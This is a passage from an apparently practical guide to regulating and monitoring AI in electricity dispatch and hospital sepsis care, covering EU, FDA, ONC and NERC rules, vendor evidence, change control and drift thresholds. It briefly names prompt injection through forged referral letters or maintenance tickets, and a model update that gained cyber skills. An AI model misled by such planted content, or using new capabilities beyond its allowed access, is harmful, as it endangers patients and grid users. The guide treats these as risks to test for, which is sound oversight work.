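The Omnibus postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for AI in electricity supply and to 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. The new dates don't depend on the technical standards being ready, so Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to expect another extension. By October 2026, only one of the planned standards, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

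A system already in use on the relevant date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. This gives vendors a reason to sell early and to describe later updates as minor. Operators should therefore not use the legal definition of "significant change" to decide when to repeat an assessment.

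### What must the vendor and the operator each show?

The AI Act divides the work between the provider, usually the vendor, and the deployer, which here means the grid company or hospital.

| Subject | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Writes instructions that state the purpose, the accuracy and the known risks | Follows the instructions |
| Data | Shows that the training and test data suit the purpose, and checks them for bias | Makes sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative |
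| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Assigns trained people who have the authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Monitors the product after sale and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, suspends it if it presents a serious risk, and tells the provider |

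The provider also has to complete a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the requirements. A notified body takes part in the assessment of a medical device like the agent in Case B, but the provider of an AI system for electricity supply normally assesses its own product. The company in Case A could therefore receive a declaration of conformity that nobody outside the vendor has checked, so it should ask for the evidence behind it.

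An operator can become the provider without intending to. If the hospital in Case B bought a general-purpose AI system and turned it into a sepsis agent, it would probably take over the provider's duties. Under the Omnibus, the original vendor would have to tell the hospital about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The vendor does not have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one, so the hospital should look for such a clause before it starts building.

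Both sides must already support their staff's understanding of AI. The European Union has made clear that they don't have to guarantee any particular level of understanding, so a training course may satisfy the law even if the staff who took it still miss most planted errors.

### When does the FDA regulate a hospital's AI?

In the US, the main legal question for a hospital's AI is whether the software is a medical device. In 2016, Congress excluded some decision support from that definition, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exclusion. Software has to meet four conditions to qualify:

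1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

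Case B's flags fit the fourth condition poorly because a risk score from a trained model gives a doctor little to review, and sepsis leaves her limited time to do it. The FDA's 2022 guidance listed a sepsis alarm as an example of a device. The agent would also fail the first condition if it analysed a continuous signal from a bedside monitor. The draft orders are more likely to qualify, provided the doctor can see the blood results and the guideline behind each one. One product can therefore have both regulated and unregulated functions.

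The revised guidance replaced the 2022 version in January 2026. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the FDA issued it without asking for public comment and that the text doesn't specifically mention AI. A hospital won't find a ruling on language models there, so it should ask the vendor to state in writing which functions the FDA has authorised and why any others are exempt.

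If the vendor relies on the fourth condition, the hospital can check that claim against its own test results. The condition concerns what the software is intended to do, as worded in Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). But if doctors miss most of the planted errors, their independent review offers little protection, whether or not the product is legally exempt.

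### Health-record developers will have to disclose less

Until 28 December 2026, federal certification rules require developers of health record software to describe the predictive AI they supply. The description of a predictive tool has 31 items. These include the tool's output, intended use, out-of-scope uses, and training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). The California Attorney General (2026) compared this "model card" to a nutrition label when writing about the proposal to abolish it.

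ONC, the federal health-technology office previously called ASTP, published the rule that removes these duties on 28 October. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the rule also ends the requirement for developers to manage the risks of predictive tools. The change reduces developers' costs, but a hospital that wants the same information will have to get it through its contract. National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* notes that developers may still have obligations under customer contracts, FDA requirements and nondiscrimination law.

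The old list is still a good template. Developers had to have the information ready by the end of 2024, so the document a hospital asks for probably exists already. The hospital should also save any model cards it can open now, in case a later software update removes them.

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy and openness with patients, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, risk and bias, and staff training. The two organisations presented it as voluntary and planned to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification. Its advice on monitoring and local checks is useful, but it sets no minimum scores for performance, so a hospital could follow all of it and still connect an inaccurate model.

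### What do the grid security standards leave out?

Companies that own or run the US bulk power system, roughly the large power stations and high-voltage lines, must follow NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards. The standards mostly exclude local distribution. Fines can exceed $1 million a day for each violation.

The strictest requirements apply to computer systems whose failure or misuse could harm the grid within 15 minutes. If the assistant in Case A could send commands, it would almost certainly meet this test. At the "recommend" level, the company might argue that the assistant doesn't meet it, because a dispatcher has to act first. That argument is weaker if dispatchers rely on the assistant during emergencies. The company should settle the question with its compliance staff before connecting the assistant.

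A system that meets the test must sit inside a protected network boundary with controlled remote access. The company must install security patches, log events, prepare for recovery and remove staff's access when they leave. It must also record the system's approved configuration and authorise any changes to it. The supply-chain standard requires a plan for managing vendor risks, including known vulnerabilities and proof that software is authentic.

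These standards treat AI like any other software. They don't test whether the assistant's advice is accurate, how it performs in a storm, whether a maintenance ticket could mislead it, or how often dispatchers accept its mistakes. A company can secure the connection and comply fully even if the assistant gives bad advice.

The configuration record also may not show when a vendor replaces a language model in its cloud. If the assistant's program runs on the company's server but calls that model, the software on the server stays the same when the model changes. The company should add the model's version to the record even if the standards don't require it. The standards also require the company to protect detailed information about its network, which limits what it can send to the cloud.

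NIST's profile for critical infrastructure may eventually fill part of the gap. According to Sheh and Stanley, it will help operators communicate their requirements to AI developers and suppliers. Their examples include monitoring for conditions outside "verified regions of validity", which resembles the idea of scope used here. In April 2026, NIST's *Concept Note* invited operators to join a community that would comment on the work. NIST had released no draft by June, so an operator that plans to connect a system soon shouldn't wait for the profile.

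### What should an operator get from the vendor?

Because the rules guarantee little, the operator has to write its requests into the contract, preferably before choosing a product. The table shows what to ask for and how to respond to a refusal.

| Evidence | What it should contain | If the vendor refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources, dates, places and the outcome the model learned to predict | Treat local conditions as new to the model and extend the shadow trial |
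| Test results by group or condition | Numbers of cases and errors for each age group, ward, season or type of fault | Run these tests locally and approve only the groups that pass |
| Known failures | Past incidents, unresolved faults and uses the vendor advises against | Ask existing customers, and spend more time trying to make the system fail |
| Components | The underlying model and version, tools, software libraries and outside services | Assume the most capable model on the market, and block every connection the product doesn't need |
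| Hosting | Where the model runs, who can read the data and what happens during an outage | Send it no patient records or network diagrams |
| Updates | Written notice, time to test, and a way to postpone or reverse an update | Connect only a version that the vendor can't change remotely |

Sheh and Stanley mention an AI bill of materials, a list of the parts that make up a system. If someone discovers a fault in a widely used model, the operator can use the list to quickly find out which of its products use that model.

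A vendor may reasonably object that a full account of known failures would help attackers, and that the training data may include other hospitals' records. The operator can offer to sign a confidentiality agreement or to have an independent assessor examine the material. The operator can also learn which years and hospitals the training records came from without seeing the records.

An operator can often run its own tests when the vendor's results are missing, but it can't so easily find out about updates the vendor doesn't announce. Suppose the hospital in Case B spends eight months testing 2,995 draft orders, and the vendor changes the model the next day without telling anyone. The hospital would then be relying on evidence about a product it no longer has. If a vendor insists on unannounced updates, that is sufficient reason not to connect the system for a high-consequence use.

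An operator can partly protect itself against unannounced changes to an AI agent by running a fixed set of test cases every night in an isolated copy of the system. If the agent normally handles about 48 of 50 cases correctly and suddenly handles only 40, something has probably changed. But these tests can miss a change that affects only unusual cases, so they are a poor substitute for being told about changes.

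### How does a change control plan work?

AI developers often want to update a model after the FDA has authorised it, and a separate application for every update would be slow. Congress therefore allowed the FDA in 2022 to approve certain changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA finalised its guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024. Suppose the vendor in Case B wants to retrain its sepsis score every year. The process would work like this:

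1. **Describe the changes.** The vendor lists the specific changes it expects to make. "Retrain the score on newer adult patients, using the same inputs" might be acceptable, while "improve the model" is too vague. It also states whether updates are automatic and whether every hospital gets the same version. The changes have to keep the product within its intended use.
2. **Write the protocol.** For each change, the vendor explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It sets the pass marks now. For example, the new version might have to find at least 60% of sepsis cases overall and at least 55% in every age group.
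3. **Assess the impact.** The vendor compares the benefits and risks of each change, considers how several changes might interact, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.
4. **Obtain authorisation.** The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device. If it agrees, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. **Make and test a change.** The vendor follows the protocol and keeps records. If a new version finds 64% of cases overall but only 49% among patients over 80, it fails and the vendor can't release it under the plan.
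6. **Tell users.** The vendor releases a version that passes and updates the product information to describe what has changed.
7. **Go back to the FDA for anything else.** If the vendor wants to add children or a new input that the plan doesn't mention, it has to follow the ordinary rules, which may require a new application.

The plan's main strength is that the vendor commits to pass marks before seeing the results. Its weakness for a hospital is that the agreement is between the vendor and the FDA. A new version could pass on combined data from 20 hospitals and still do worse at one of them, so each hospital needs to repeat its local check.

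Plans of this kind also work better for a risk score than for a general-purpose language model. The vendor can describe a risk score's yearly retraining in advance, but it can hardly predict everything that will change when it replaces one language model with another. The new model may draft better orders but be more easily misled by a forged referral letter.

### When should the assessment be repeated?

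An operator can write its own change control plan, even for a system that needs no regulatory approval. The plan lists which parts of the assessment to repeat for each kind of change.

| Trigger | Example | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The vendor replaces the language model in Case A | Tests of the approved task, unwanted capability, false information and prompt injection, then a shadow trial |
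| New tools or authority | The assistant gains permission to send commands | The consequence tier, the map of its reach, the STPA table, and tests of the filter and fallback |
| Changed equipment or population | The hospital replaces its laboratory analyser or opens a cancer ward | The local accuracy check, with separate results for the new data or patients |
| Drift beyond a set limit | The agent misses more sepsis cases than the limit allows | An investigation of the cause, then all the tests for a new version if the vendor retrains the model |
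| Incident or near miss | A doctor catches an order based on an invented blood result | The hazard analysis and tests for that kind of failure, with the affected function switched off |

Repeating only the affected parts of the assessment saves time, but the operator has to know what the change affects. This is fairly easy to work out for a new laboratory analyser but harder for a new language model, because an update meant to improve one skill can alter others. The operator should therefore repeat a broad set of tests after a model update, even if the vendor calls the update small.

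Several small changes can add up to a large one. In Case B, the hospital might add a new ward in March, a new tool in May and a new prompt in July, each with a brief check. The system would then be noticeably different from the one tested in the original trial. If the approval expires after a set period, such as 12 months, someone has to examine the whole system again.

A change outside the operator's network can also be a reason to repeat the assessment. If an operator learns that an update has given the model inside its product new cyber skills, as AISI found with Claude Mythos Preview, it should reconsider what its agent could do with the access it already has. It should do the same if it learns of an incident at another operator with the same product.

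### A monitoring rule for the sepsis agent

A rule for drift has to specify what staff measure, how often, and what they do at each result. Suppose the agent in Case B found 80% of sepsis cases in its shadow trial, while the nurses' early-warning score found 65% of the same cases. The hospital treats about 100 patients with sepsis each quarter. Doctors who can't see the agent's flags review the records to confirm those cases, and check a random sample of other patients for sepsis that everyone missed. The hospital then counts how many of the 100 the agent flagged in time:

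- **72 or more:** the agent stays in use.
- **65 to 71:** the hospital investigates within two weeks and adds no new wards or functions.
- **Fewer than 65:** the hospital switches the agent off and relies on the nurses' score until a new assessment is complete.

The lower limit is based on the fallback, the nurses' score, because an agent that finds fewer cases than that score isn't worth its risks. The upper limit allows for chance. An agent that still finds 80% of cases in the long run has only about a 2% chance of finding fewer than 72 in any given quarter. A higher limit would detect problems sooner but cause more unnecessary investigations.

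The rule is slow to detect a moderate decline. If the agent's true rate falls to 70%, the count has about a 62% chance of dropping below 72 in the first quarter and about an 86% chance of doing so at least once in two quarters. Over those six months, the agent would miss about 20 more patients than before.

The hospital therefore also needs a faster signal, even a crude one. If the agent normally flags 12 patients a day, or 84 a week, staff could investigate any week with fewer than 57 flags or more than 111. Chance alone would cause such a week about once in seven years. A failed laboratory feed could cause one immediately, but so could a flu outbreak. The weekly count can't show whether the flags are correct, so the hospital still needs the quarterly review.

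The hospital should keep comparing the agent with the 80% it originally approved. If it resets the baseline after every update, the agent could fall from 80% to 71% over three updates, because each three-point drop might look too small to matter.
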